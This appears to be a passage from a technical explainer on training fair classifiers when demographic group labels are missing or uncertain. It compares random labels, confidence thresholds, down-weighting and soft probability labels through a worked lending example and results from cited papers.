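A: (160 + 100)/400 = 65%

B: (65 + 50)/200 = 57.5%

The gap is 7.5 points, and it would be the same at any other approval rate for the uncertain people, so they cancel out. But the gap among the certain people is 15 points. The random labels halve both the measured gap and the pressure that a given λ puts on the model. Kenfack and colleagues avoid this by applying the constraint only to people whose predicted group is sufficiently certain.

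A developer who limits the gap instead of penalising it can correct for the dilution. Random labelling errors multiply the gap by one minus the sum of two shares, the share of people wrongly included in each group. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) therefore tightens the limit by the same factor. If the lender's uncertain people were a random sample, the shares would be 1/6 for A and 1/3 for B, and the lender would have to keep the measured gap below 5 points to keep the true gap below 10. If everyone had a random label, the shares would add up to 1 and no limit would help. The correction only partly fits CGL, because CGL's errors are concentrated among people whose features make their group hard to predict, rather than spread at random.

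Once the uncertain people have cancelled out, only the certain ones affect the estimate. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026) analyzes the effect of a similar restriction on regression estimates of how an outcome differs between groups. Raising the confidence threshold steadily increases the variance, because fewer people remain. The bias can shrink to zero and then grow again, so a stricter threshold does not guarantee a more accurate estimate.

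### When the cancellation is inexact

The second proof makes the same simplification as the first. It divides by the true group shares, while the training program divides by the shares of the assigned labels. These shares are equal only if the people whose labels are certain have the same group mix as everyone else in their outcome class.

They often won't. Suppose the group classifier recognises members of A more easily, so that the 300 certain good payers consist of 260 from A and 40 from B, with approval rates still at 80% for A and 65% for B. CGL again labels the 300 uncertain people as about 200 A and 100 B, so about 460 people are labelled A and 140 B. The measured gap now depends on how many uncertain people the lender approves.

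| Approval rate among uncertain people | Gap if 200 A and 100 B are certain | Gap if 260 A and 40 B are certain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 points | 12.7 points |
| 70% | 7.5 points | 7.1 points |
| 90% | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |

In the last column, the lender can nearly eliminate the measured gap by approving more uncertain people, without changing a single decision about someone whose group it knows. The reason is that uncertain people make up 71% of those labelled B but only 43% of those labelled A, so their approval rate moves B's average more. If s is the share of people labelled A, an uncertain person's average influence is

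π/s − (1 − π)/(1 − s)

With π = 0.67 and s = 0.77, this comes to −0.56. It is zero only when s equals π.

This leftover influence at least has the right sign, because if A is over-represented among the certain people, B must be over-represented among the uncertain ones. In the example, 160 of the 300 uncertain people belong to B, and the true average influence of all 300 is −0.9. A developer who wants exact cancellation can draw the random labels from the group mix of the certain people, here 13 to 2, instead of from P(A|Y). The measured gap then returns to 7.5 points at every approval rate.

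### Why random labels act as regularisation

Even with matching group mixes, the fairness penalty still has some effect on uncertain people during training. The two propositions describe a signed difference averaged over a whole population, where chance differences between random groups cancel. Fair training methods minimise a quantity that cannot be negative, such as the squared difference between the groups' average scores. They compute it on batches, the small samples of data used for each model update, so chance differences do not fully cancel.

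Two groups formed at random from the same batch almost never have exactly the same average score. If s² is now the variance of the scores, and the groups contain n_A and n_B people, the expected squared difference between their averages is

s² · (1/n_A + 1/n_B)

The lender approves 75% of its good payers. If good payers are randomly assigned to groups of 40 and 20, the groups' approval rates typically differ by about 12 points, although the true gap is zero. With groups of 4,000 and 2,000, the difference is about 1.2 points. More generally, *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) proved that, for a broad family of fairness penalties, the penalty measured on a finite sample is on average at least as high as its true value. That average is strictly too high when both groups have the same distribution of predictions, unless all the predictions are identical.

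Training can reduce this chance difference only by reducing s², which means bringing the predictions closer together. Treating A and B more equally wouldn't help, because the random groups are already equal on average. The random labels therefore act as a regulariser, a term that discourages a model from fitting individual examples too closely. For equal opportunity, this need not conflict with accuracy, because the penalty compares people with the same true outcome, and a perfect model would give all of them the same prediction. A demographic parity penalty compares everyone, so it would also push good and bad payers' scores together.

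The strength of the effect depends on the batch size, which developers usually choose for other reasons. *fairret* (2023), a paper on fairness penalties for neural networks, reports that the average penalty over batches came close to its full-data value once batches held about 1,024 people. In very small batches, the penalty carried almost no information because some groups were missing. On a dataset with 1,413 training examples, Rychener and colleagues found that accuracy and fairness varied strongly with batch size under the ordinary penalty. When they corrected the penalty by leaving out each example's comparison with itself, the results hardly depended on batch size. With this correction, the chance difference between random groups would add nothing to the penalty on average, so this source of regularisation would disappear.

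Some methods compare the features that a neural network computes internally, instead of its final predictions. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is small when examples from different groups are about as similar to each other as examples from the same group. For two samples of m examples from the same distribution, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2008), in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem*, bound its upward bias by

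√(2 · E[k(x, x) − k(x, x′)]/m)

where k measures similarity and x and x′ are two independent examples. Under a common choice of k, identical examples have a similarity of 1. If the average similarity between different examples is 0.5, the bound for m = 100 is 0.10. If it is 0.9, the bound falls to 0.045. Here too, the model can lower the penalty on random groups by making people's features more alike.

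In one of the methods that Jung and colleagues combined with CGL, the effect does not fade as batches grow. MMD-based Fair Distillation (MFD), from Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition*, starts with a "teacher" model trained for accuracy alone and uses it to train a fairer "student". Instead of comparing the student's groups with each other, the penalty compares each of them with the teacher's average over all groups in the same outcome class:

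penalty = Σ D²(teacher's features in class y, student's features in group a and class y)

The sum runs over all groups a and classes y, and D is the maximum mean discrepancy. If the group labels are random, each "group" is a sample of the whole class. The penalty still falls when the student's features for that class become more like the teacher's, so uncertain people continue to affect the model. The method can transfer what the teacher has learned without any correct group labels, but it needs correct ones to bring the real groups' features closer together. The results on UTKFace fit this account. When nine tenths of the group labels were random, MFD reached an accuracy of 82.0%, compared with 80.3% for training without a penalty, but it reduced the largest equal opportunity gap only from 39 points to 37.

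## How can the fairness penalty be limited to people whose group is certain?

CGL removes uncertain people from the fairness penalty only on average, and the random labels it gives them dilute the gap among everyone else. Kenfack and colleagues' method, FairDSR, uses no random labels. It trains a group classifier that reports how uncertain each prediction is, then runs a fair training method on only the people whose predictions have low uncertainty.

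FairDSR starts from two datasets, one that records people's groups but not their outcomes and another that records outcomes but not groups. In the main experiments, the first dataset holds 20% of the data and is used only to train the group classifier. CGL also uses these people's data to train the target classifier, which makes the actual decisions.

### Training the group classifier

The group classifier is a neural network in two versions. The student learns from the data, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student minimises L_group + c · L_consistency, where

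L_group = −(1/n₂) Σ [a · log s(x) + (1 − a) · log(1 − s(x))]

L_consistency = (1/(n₁ + n₂)) Σ (z_student(x) − z_teacher(x))², summed over people with u(x) < R

The first sum runs over the n₂ people with a recorded group, where a = 1 for members of A, a = 0 for members of B, and s(x) is the student's predicted probability that the person belongs to A. (Kenfack and colleagues print this loss without the minus sign, but minimising it that way would favour wrong predictions.) The second sum also includes the n₁ people without a recorded group. It compares the two networks' raw outputs, before their conversion to probabilities, and skips anyone whose uncertainty u(x) reaches a limit R. To keep training from diverging early on, R and the factor c both start low and rise as it proceeds.

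The teacher does not learn from the data directly. If θ stands for the student's weights and ω for the teacher's, each update sets

ω ← α · ω + (1 − α) · θ, with α = 0.99

If one of the student's weights jumps from 1 to 2, the teacher's corresponding weight moves from 1 to 1.01. An old version of the student loses half its share in the teacher's average every 69 updates. A single version's uncertainty can depend on accidents such as the order of the training data, and averaging over versions reduces their effect.

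The uncertainty is the entropy of the teacher's group probabilities, which Kenfack and colleagues average over several runs with random parts of the network switched off:

u(x) = −Σ pₐ(x) · log pₐ(x), summed over the groups

With two groups, the entropy of a person's group probabilities is 0 when the group is certain and 0.69 when each group has a probability of one half. It is 0.20 when the more likely group has a probability of 0.95, and 0.61 when that probability is 0.70.

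On Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the consistency loss lowered the mean uncertainty from 0.19 to 0.15 and improved the final trade-off curve. But lower uncertainty does not necessarily mean better predictions. For people without a recorded group, the loss only rewards the student network for agreeing with earlier versions of itself, so it could also make the network more confident in its mistakes.

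The group classifier uses every input feature but not the outcome, so its p(x) is the right probability for demographic parity but not for equal opportunity.

### Enforcing the constraint with exponentiated gradient

In the second stage, FairDSR keeps the people with u(x) ≤ H, gives them pseudo-group labels and trains the target classifier on them under a fairness constraint. The limit H is separate from R, which matters only for training the group classifier. With H = 0.45, FairDSR keeps people whose predicted group has a probability of at least about 0.83.

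Kenfack and colleagues mostly enforce the constraint with exponentiated gradient. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) designed this method in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* to work with any classifier that can learn from weighted examples. For demographic parity, it tries to minimize error while keeping every group's approval rate within ε of the overall rate. The lender approves 52% of all applicants, so group A is 8 points above that rate and group B is 12 points below.

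Each group could be too high or too low, which makes four constraints for two groups. Each constraint k has a multiplier λₖ, which plays the part of the penalty strength λ, except that the algorithm sets it instead of the developer. The algorithm also keeps a running score vₖ for each constraint:

1. Set every vₖ to zero.
2. Set λₖ = B · exp(vₖ)/(1 + Σ exp(v)), where B caps the sum of the multipliers.
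3. Train the classifier that has the lowest total cost under these multipliers.
4. Measure how far the classifier breaks each constraint, and add η · (violation − ε) to vₖ, where η is a step size.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average of the classifiers and the average of the multipliers are close to an equilibrium, at which changing either one alone would bring almost no gain.

The result is a randomised classifier, which picks one of the trained models at random for each decision. Two identical applicants can therefore get different answers.

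In step 3, refusing someone who would repay costs 1, and so does approving someone who would not. Approving a member of group a costs an additional

λₐ/pₐ − Σ λ

where pₐ is the group's share of the training data, λₐ is its "too high" multiplier minus its "too low" multiplier, and the sum adds these differences over all groups. Take B = 1, η = 2 and ε = 0.02. In the first round all four multipliers are 0.2 and cancel out, so the first model is the lender's ordinary one. Its violations raise λ_A to 0.063 and lower λ_B to −0.095. In the second round, approving a member of A costs an extra 0.14 and approving a member of B costs 0.20 less. The algorithm then turns these costs into weighted training examples:

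| Applicant | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Decision to learn | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 1 | 0.14 | Approve | 0.86 |
| A, would not repay | 0 | 1.14 | Refuse | 1.14 |
| B, would repay | 1 | −0.20 | Approve | 1.20 |
| B, would not repay | 0 | 0.80 | Refuse | 0.80 |

The classifier can decide without an applicant's group label. Among people with group probability p(x), the extra penalties average 0.34 · (p(x) − 0.6), so the best classifier approves those whose probability of repaying exceeds 0.5 + 0.17 · (p(x) − 0.6). This rule has the same form as the optimal rule that Song, Yang and colleagues derived.

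Agarwal and colleagues prove that the final classifier's error is close to the lowest that the constraint allows. Its approval rates may exceed the limit by a term that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of people in each group. If filtering by uncertainty cuts group B from 400 people to 100, that term doubles. The guarantee covers only the population that the training data represent, which after filtering is people whose group is easy to predict, sorted by predicted rather than true group.

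Because the method has to store every model it trains, *FIFA* (2022), a paper on fairness with imbalanced data, recommends a grid search for large models. With two groups, the extra costs of A and B are tied together, so a grid search for demographic parity only has to try values of one number. It returns a single model without randomisation. With four groups it would have to search three dimensions, or six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends the underlying approach to more than two outcomes.

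### Removal, exemption and down-weighting

"Limiting the penalty to certain people" can mean three different things in training:

- **Removal** deletes uncertain people from the training data.
- **Exemption** keeps them in the main loss but leaves them out of the penalty.
- **Down-weighting** keeps them in both, but counts them less in the penalty.

Let ℓᵢ be the loss on person i, n the number of people and C the set of certain people. G_C is the gap among the people in C, and G_w is a gap between weighted averages, in which each person counts in proportion to a certainty weight wᵢ. The three objectives are:

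removal: (1/|C|) Σ ℓᵢ over C + λ · G_C

exemption: (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ over everyone + λ · G_C

down-weighting: (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ over everyone + λ · G_w

Exemption is down-weighting with weights of 1 for certain people and 0 for everyone else.

Here is an invented batch of ten applicants. With H = 0.45, the first six are certain.

| Applicant | Predicted group | Probability of that group | Would repay? | Decision |
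|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.95 | Yes | Approve |
| 2 | A | 0.95 | No | Approve (error) |
| 3 | A | 0.95 | No | Refuse |
| 4 | B | 0.95 | Yes | Approve |
| 5 | B | 0.95 | Yes | Refuse (error) |
| 6 | B | 0.95 | No | Refuse |
| 7 | A | 0.70 | Yes | Approve |
| 8 | A | 0.70 | Yes | Refuse (error) |
| 9 | B | 0.70 | Yes | Approve |
| 10 | B | 0.70 | No | Refuse |

The loss is the error rate, G is the demographic parity gap and λ is 0.5. Down-weighting uses w = 1 − u/0.69, which gives 0.71 for the people whose group is certain and 0.12 for the others. The last column shows what happens if the model corrects its mistake on applicant 8.

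| Objective | Error rate | Gap | Total | Total if it approves applicant 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Removal | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Exemption | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.367 |
| Down-weighting | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.375 |

Without relaxation, approving applicant 8 lowers the error rate by 10 points but widens the gap by 20, so at λ = 0.5 the total does not change. With any higher λ, refusing this good payer would give the lower total, because of a group label that has a 30% chance of being wrong. Exemption gives the model the full benefit of correcting the mistake, and down-weighting gives it three quarters. Removal takes applicant 8 out of the data, so approving them does not change the total. The model might still approve applicant 8, but only if it learns to do so from the people who remain.

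The same λ has a different effect in each objective. Removal drops people from the main loss as well as the penalty, so each remaining error counts for a sixth of the batch instead of a tenth. Exemption keeps everyone in the main loss but concentrates the penalty on fewer people. Suppose the group is certain for half of the lender's applicants, and the multipliers and group shares are those of the second round above. Approving a certain member of A then carries an extra penalty of 0.14 under removal, 0.27 under exemption and 0.23 under down-weighting with the weights from the batch. For an uncertain person labelled A, the extra penalty is zero under exemption and 0.04 under down-weighting. A fair comparison therefore needs each method's whole trade-off curve, not results at a single λ.

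### Which operation does each variant perform?

The main version of FairDSR, called "certain", removes people whose group is too uncertain from the training data. Its second stage restricts the whole training set to people with u(x) ≤ H, which Kenfack and colleagues describe as pruning. The paper's abstract could suggest that the others are only exempted from the penalty, since it describes enforcing fairness on the people whose groups are least uncertain. Removal makes the method easy to use, because an existing fair training program can run unchanged on the shorter dataset. Wang and colleagues' survey accordingly classes FairDSR as pre-processing, along with CGL.

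Kenfack and colleagues introduced a "weighted" variant, which uses down-weighting, because removal can reduce accuracy. It applies the constraint to everyone but gives higher weights to people whose group is less uncertain. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a formula for the weights. The documentation for their code lists options for true group labels, all predicted labels and two ways of selecting people whose group is certain, but none for weighting. Anyone reproducing the variant therefore has to choose the weights, and the choice matters. If the weights in the batch were the group probabilities, 0.95 and 0.70, the gap would be 22 points, close to the 20 points without relaxation.

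Neither variant exempts people whose group is uncertain, although Agarwal and colleagues' framework allows it. Its constraints can apply to any subset of people, as long as the target classifier's decisions don't affect who belongs to that subset. FairDSR determines whose group is certain before it trains the target classifier, so a constraint could apply to only those people. CGL comes closest to this exemption among the methods so far.

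Without a test of exemption, the results are harder to interpret. On Adult, the weighted variant was more accurate than the certain one but left a larger demographic parity gap. The variants differ both in how much data trains the model and in whom the penalty covers, and only such a test could separate the two effects. Comparisons between the certain variant and CGL have the same problem. Kenfack and colleagues also trained a variant only on uncertain people, without any penalty, but that raises different questions.

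### Uncertain groups in graph data

In some datasets people are connected, for example by friendships on a social network. A graph neural network makes predictions about each person by combining that person's features with those of their neighbours. Members of the same group often have more connections with one another, so a person's neighbours can reveal that person's group even if the person's own features do not. *Say No to the Discrimination* (2020) studied fair training for such data when the group is recorded for only a small set of people. Its method, FairGNN, predicts the missing groups and uses adversarial training to enforce fairness.

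A later method, FairGLite, uses down-weighting. In Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, each node's weight in the fairness penalty is its confidence divided by the total confidence of its predicted group:

αᵢ = conf(i)/Σ conf(k)

The penalty is a confidence-weighted maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups' internal features, while the loss for predicting the outcome has no confidence weights. The paper also describes a threshold τ that separates high from low confidence, but τ does not appear in the formula, so the relaxation is mild. If confidence is the highest predicted probability, it lies between 0.5 and 1 when there are two groups. Even a node that is equally likely to belong to either group then keeps at least half the weight of a node in the same group whose label is certain.

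Wang and colleagues tested FairGLite on Credit, a dataset of 30,000 card holders linked by similar spending and payment behaviour, using age as the group. Compared with an ordinary graph network, it reduced the demographic parity gap from 11.7 points to 3.5, but also lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 74.3%. Performance was worse without the confidence weights. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning under a full-strength constraint from nodes whose group is guessed with low confidence. They criticise earlier methods for ignoring that advantaged people may disclose their group more readily. But in their experiments they hid 40% of the training and validation group labels at random, so the results do not show how the weights perform when disclosure is uneven.

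FGLISA, from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information*, keeps uncertain nodes in the fairness penalty. It first learns two summaries of each node, one for information related to the group and one for everything else, and trains them to be as unrelated as possible. This is meant to keep traits such as race from confusing a prediction of gender. It then uses the group probabilities directly in the fairness loss, without a confidence threshold or confidence weights. The loss measures how closely the model's predictions match the probabilities of belonging to each group, and penalises the difference between the two groups. In the part of the loss that covers all nodes, a node with a probability of one half contributes equally to both sides of the comparison. Other parts average over the predicted groups, and there the node counts fully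 as a member of one group.

On Credit, FGLISA reached an accuracy of 75.8% with a gap of 5.8 points. The best competing method in the same test had a gap of 6.4 points, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. These figures are not directly comparable with FairGLite's, because the two papers report different results for the same competitor. FairAC, another method for graphs with missing groups, has an accuracy of 69.7% on Credit in the FGLISA paper and 74.8% in the FairGLite paper.

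Wang and colleagues also identify a problem that can arise in any method that trains the group classifier and the target classifier together. Training can lower the fairness loss by changing the predicted groups instead of the decisions. In the batch of ten applicants, moving applicant 7 from A to B would bring both groups' approval rates to 50% and the measured gap to zero without changing any decision. People whose group is uncertain are the easiest to move, because changing their predicted group adds little to the group classifier's own loss. FGLISA prevents this by training the group predictions first and treating them as fixed while it reduces the fairness loss. CGL and FairDSR also avoid it because they finish training the group classifier before starting on the target classifier.

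## Is it better to use the group probabilities themselves?

A confidence threshold of 0.80 gives full weight to a person with a group probability of 0.81 and randomises or drops a person with 0.79. Soft group labels avoid this jump. Someone with p(x) = 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B, as in the weighted estimator of disparity. The developer can then train on everyone without choosing a threshold.

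### What the best group-blind classifier does

Under a demographic parity penalty, the best classifier that cannot see the group shifts each applicant's bar by t · (p(x) − π), where t grows with the penalty. Song and colleagues also give this rule in a more general form. If η(x) is the probability that an applicant with features x would repay, the lender should approve if

η(x) > α + t · (p(x) − ᾱ)

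Here α is the cost of a wrong approval as a share of the two error costs combined (0.5 when they are equal). The reference point ᾱ depends on how the lender measures disparity. If the lender uses the difference in approval rates, ᾱ is π. If the lender wants group B's approval rate to be at least 80% of group A's, the same algebra gives π/(π + 0.8(1 − π)). With π = 0.6, the approval bar then does not change for people with p(x) = 0.65, rather than 0.60.

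For equal opportunity the adjustment multiplies the applicant's chance of repaying. The lender approves if

η(x) · [1 − c · (p₁(x) − π₁)] > α

where p₁(x) and π₁ refer to good payers only and c plays the part of t. With π₁ = 2/3, c = 0.5 and equal error costs, the bar is 0.58 for someone with p₁(x) = 0.95 and 0.42 for someone with p₁(x) = 0.30.

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, derive the same kind of rule by limiting the gap instead of penalizing it. The shift is then just large enough to bring the gap down to the limit. They note that the direction of each person's shift is in effect a guess at that person's group, and the size of the shift reflects the confidence in that guess. The ideal constraint therefore relaxes automatically where p(x) is close to π.

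The table compares the bars that different labels produce under demographic parity, with π = 0.6, t = 0.3 and equal error costs. It assumes that 60% of the people with assigned labels are labeled A. For random labels, it shows the average effect.

| p(x) | Ideal rule and soft labels | Hard labels | Random labels below a confidence of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
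| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With hard labels, two applicants whose group probabilities differ by only 0.02 can face cutoffs 30 points apart. Assigning labels at random to applicants with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 replaces that jump with two smaller ones, at 0.2 and 0.8. Using the probabilities themselves as soft labels removes the jumps entirely.

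### Why soft labels can replace real ones

Ordinary training can reach the ideal rule. Let s(x) be the model's raw score, with approval when it is above zero. For each person, the developer adds a fairness term to the usual logistic loss:

logistic loss + t · (p(x) − π) · s(x)

With enough data and a flexible model, the score that minimises this total corresponds to a probability of η(x) − t · (p(x) − π), and the model approves when that exceeds one half. With recorded group labels, the developer would use 1 or 0 in place of p(x). If the probabilities are right, those ones and zeros average to p(x) among people with the same features, so with enough data soft labels lead to the same classifier as recorded ones.

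Only some smooth losses work this way. Song and colleagues prove that the main loss and the fairness loss must have matching slopes at the decision boundary, so a developer has to choose the two together. The logistic loss and a linear fairness term meet this condition. There is also an upper limit on t, because the adjusted probability has to stay between 0 and 1. For an applicant with η(x) = 0.1 and p(x) = 0.9, any t above 0.33 would make the adjusted value negative, and training would push the score down indefinitely.

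Soft labels don't have the regularising side effect of random labels, an effect that sometimes helps accuracy. If everyone in a small batch has p(x) = π, soft labels split each person between the two groups in the same proportion, so the measured gap is exactly zero.

Even the ideal rule loses accuracy when the classifier cannot use group membership. In one of Hou and Zhang's simulations, the lowest possible error under an equal opportunity limit of 20 points was 21.7% for a group-blind classifier and 15.5% for one that used group membership. Under a limit of 8 points, the figures were 26.3% and 16.1%. A group-blind classifier has to adjust people's decision thresholds based on a guess about their group, and a tight limit may require large adjustments.

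### Constraining an upper bound on the gap

The equivalence with real labels fails if the decisions use information that the group probabilities lack. This is the usual situation with race estimates from names and addresses. Elzayn and colleagues handle it by training against their linear estimator, which they use as an upper bound on the true gap. The two soft-label estimates are always in a fixed ratio:

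weighted gap = linear gap · Var(p)/(π(1 − π))

The ratio is 1 when everyone's group is known with certainty, and the constraint becomes stricter as the probabilities become less informative. In Chen and colleagues' example of two neighbourhoods, the ratio is 0.16, so limiting the linear gap to 4 points limits the weighted gap to 0.64 points.

The method also turns the two covariance conditions behind this bound into constraints:

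minimise the loss, subject to

- linear gap ≤ ε
- E[Cov(f, A | p)] ≥ 0
- E[Cov(f, p | A)] ≥ 0

The second line requires members of A to do at least as well, on average, as members of B with the same group probability. The third requires decisions to rise with p, on average, among people of the same true group. The method checks both conditions during training on the small subset with recorded groups and computes the linear gap on everyone. It then solves the problem again with all the signs reversed and keeps the more accurate of the two models. This rules out some fair models. A model whose two covariances have opposite signs might have no gap, but the bound could not be used to certify it.

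Elzayn and colleagues tested this on 150,000 Florida voters, predicting who voted in 2016 and using the recorded race of only 1,500. They estimated race probabilities from names and neighbourhoods, and a cut-off at 0.5 would have identified only a third of the Black voters. Without a constraint, the demographic parity gap between Black and other voters was about 28 points. The method kept the average gap on new data within the limit in all 12 tests, which covered several limits and three kinds of gap, while training on the 1,500 voters alone never did. On COMPAS, a dataset of 6,128 criminal defendants, the method used race labels for a tenth of the defendants and met the limit in 34 of 36 tests.

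The comparison included a method from Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro that counts everyone in the main loss but applies the constraint only to people with a recorded group. It met the limit in none of the 12 voter tests and 3 of the 36 COMPAS tests, though on COMPAS it was the most accurate method for two of the three gaps. This method exempts more people than a rule that exempts only uncertain cases, since it also leaves out people whose group is unrecorded but easy to guess.

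Elzayn and colleagues also tried hard labels on the voter data, rounding the probabilities at a cutoff of 0.5. The hard labels always left a larger gap than their own method, with accuracy that was no lower. But the hard-label version also lacked the upper bound and the covariance constraints, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the probabilities.

### Weighting the worst group's loss

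Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, provide a cleaner comparison. Their method, PG-DRO, tries to raise accuracy in the group where the model does worst. This is a different goal from closing a gap, since it doesn't penalise the other groups for doing better. A group here is a combination of the true outcome and another attribute, such as blond men in CelebA. The method minimises

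max over groups g of [ Σ qᵢ(g) · ℓᵢ / n(g) + C/√n(g) ]

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, qᵢ(g) is its probability of belonging to group g, and n(g) is the sum of those probabilities. The second term, whose size the developer sets through C, puts extra emphasis on small groups. A blond person with a probability of 0.7 of being a man and a loss of 2 adds 1.4 to the total for blond men and 0.6 to the total for blond women. If every probability is 1 or 0, the method reduces to an existing one, G-DRO, which uses hard labels.

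Ghosal and Li ran both methods with the same group classifiers on CelebA and Waterbirds. The task in CelebA is to predict hair colour. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the group depends on the background. The figures are accuracies in the worst group.

| How the group classifier learned | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, soft | CelebA, hard | CelebA, soft |
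|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled validation set | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| 5% of that set | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Validation set plus unlabelled images | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| 5% of that set plus unlabelled images | 87.1% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| No group labels | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |

Soft labels did better in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other. Individual differences of about a point are close to the variation between runs, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Average accuracy barely changed. On CelebA, soft labels even did slightly better than G-DRO with true labels for every training image (90.0% to 88.7%), but the variation between runs was as large as the difference.

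These results favour probabilities over rounding, but the comparison is with hard labels for everyone, which is the weakest alternative. Ghosal and Li did not try random labels for the uncertain examples. PG-DRO also uses the probability of the attribute given the image, when it should use the probability given the image and the outcome. The two are nearly the same when the outcome is hair colour, because the photograph shows it. In lending, where the application does not show whether the applicant will repay, the difference can reverse the sign of a person's influence.

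### When the missing labels are not a random sample

*Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) argues that rounding group probabilities discards uncertainty and may assign a person to a group by chance. The paper also objects to CGL's threshold because its best value depends on the group shares within each outcome class. A developer who is missing many outcomes as well as group labels can't estimate those shares well.

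Fair-SS-VAE combines the group probabilities with a model of who withholds their group. Suppose that half of the people with certain features belong to group A and half to group B, and that 40% of A's members and 80% of B's decline to state their group. A then makes up 75% of the people who answer (0.30 of the total against 0.10) but only a third of those who don't (0.20 against 0.40). A group classifier trained on the people who answered would give those who didn't a 0.75 probability of belonging to A, when the right figure is 0.33. Fair-SS-VAE corrects for this by multiplying each group's probability by that group's rate of non-response.

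It has to learn those rates from incomplete data, which is difficult. On Adult, with sex as the group, it estimated rates of 43% and 86% when the true rates were 40% and 80%. When the true rates were 20% and 40%, it estimated 32% and 35%, missing most of the difference between the groups.

The fairness penalty is an average over possible group labels:

penalty = E[G(f, A₁, …, Aₙ)], with each Aᵢ drawn from person i's group probabilities

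Missing outcomes are drawn in the same way. Training draws 100 complete sets of labels, computes the gap for each and averages the results. This works with any fairness measure that a developer can compute from complete labels. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error, but for a gap between 0 and 1, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the average of 100 draws is within about 0.14 of the exact average. The actual error should be far smaller when the dataset is large, because each draw then gives nearly the same gap.

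Averaging over draws differs from counting people fractionally when G is the absolute size of the gap, because chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel. If the lender approves 75% of 60 good payers, each with a 2/3 probability of belonging to A, fractional counting gives a gap of zero. The average absolute gap over random draws is about 9 points, and taking more draws does not shrink it. Jiang and colleagues' version of soft labels therefore keeps some of the regularising effect of random labels.

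The two classifiers share part of a network, so training could lower the penalty by changing the predicted groups, as Wang and colleagues warned. Jiang and colleagues prevent this by treating the group probabilities as constants when they compute the penalty's effect on the network. The trade-off curve was usually worse without this step.

On Adult and CelebA, with a quarter of the outcomes also missing, Fair-SS-VAE had a better trade-off curve than the other methods tested, except for versions of MFD that received true labels. The comparison included MFD with predicted groups but not CGL. The experiments therefore support the method as a whole, but they don't separate the benefit of soft labels from that of modelling non-response.

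### What wrong probabilities do to the penalty

Everything so far depends on p(x) being right. Suppose the group classifier returns p(x) + e(x), where the error e(x) averages zero over the population. The measured demographic parity gap is then off by

Cov(f(x), e(x))/(π(1 − π))

and the bar for each person is off by t · e(x). Errors unrelated to the decisions do no harm to the measurement. But training chooses the decisions, and it can lower the penalty by approving more people whose errors make the gap look smaller. A model trained on wrong probabilities is therefore likely to have a larger gap than the penalty indicates.

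Hou and Zhang's experiments show how much this can matter. They compared three ways of adjusting the same initial model. The fair plug-in rule from *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* measures the gap with estimated probabilities. The other two, MBS and Hou and Zhang's own method, compare averages between the groups. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the group and a limit of 4 points on the equal opportunity gap, the average gaps on new data were 6.6 points for the plug-in rule, 3.9 for MBS and 2.8 for Hou and Zhang's method. All three had error rates of about 15%. Hou and Zhang's method also aims for a gap below the limit as a safety margin, so the plug-in rule is better compared with MBS.

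This suggests using the probabilities to decide how much each person's threshold should move relative to others', and true group labels to decide how far to move all the thresholds overall. Hou and Zhang had 16,000 people with recorded groups for the second step. A lender that knows the group of only 60 good payers might do better using probabilities for everyone in that step, even if they are slightly wrong.

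Elzayn and colleagues propose a simpler repair: regress true membership on the predicted probability among the labelled people, and use the fitted values instead. If the regression slope is β, this replaces a prediction p̂ with π + β · (p̂ − π). An overconfident group classifier has a slope below 1, and without the repair their upper bound can fall below the true gap. For example, with a slope of 0.7 and no other bias, a true gap of 20 points gives a linear estimate of 14. In their data the probabilities were somewhat too high for Black people, but the method still worked.

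### When a threshold or random label does less damage

For one person, the error in influence is proportional to |p̂ − p| with a soft label, |p − π| on average with a random label, and 1 − p with the hard label A. A random label is therefore closer to the truth on average than a soft one when the true probability p is nearer to the group share π than to the prediction p̂. For example, if π is 0.6 and p̂ is 0.9, this happens when p is between 0.6 and 0.75. The hard label beats the soft one only if the group classifier is badly underconfident, for example if it predicts 0.8 for people who belong to A 95% of the time.

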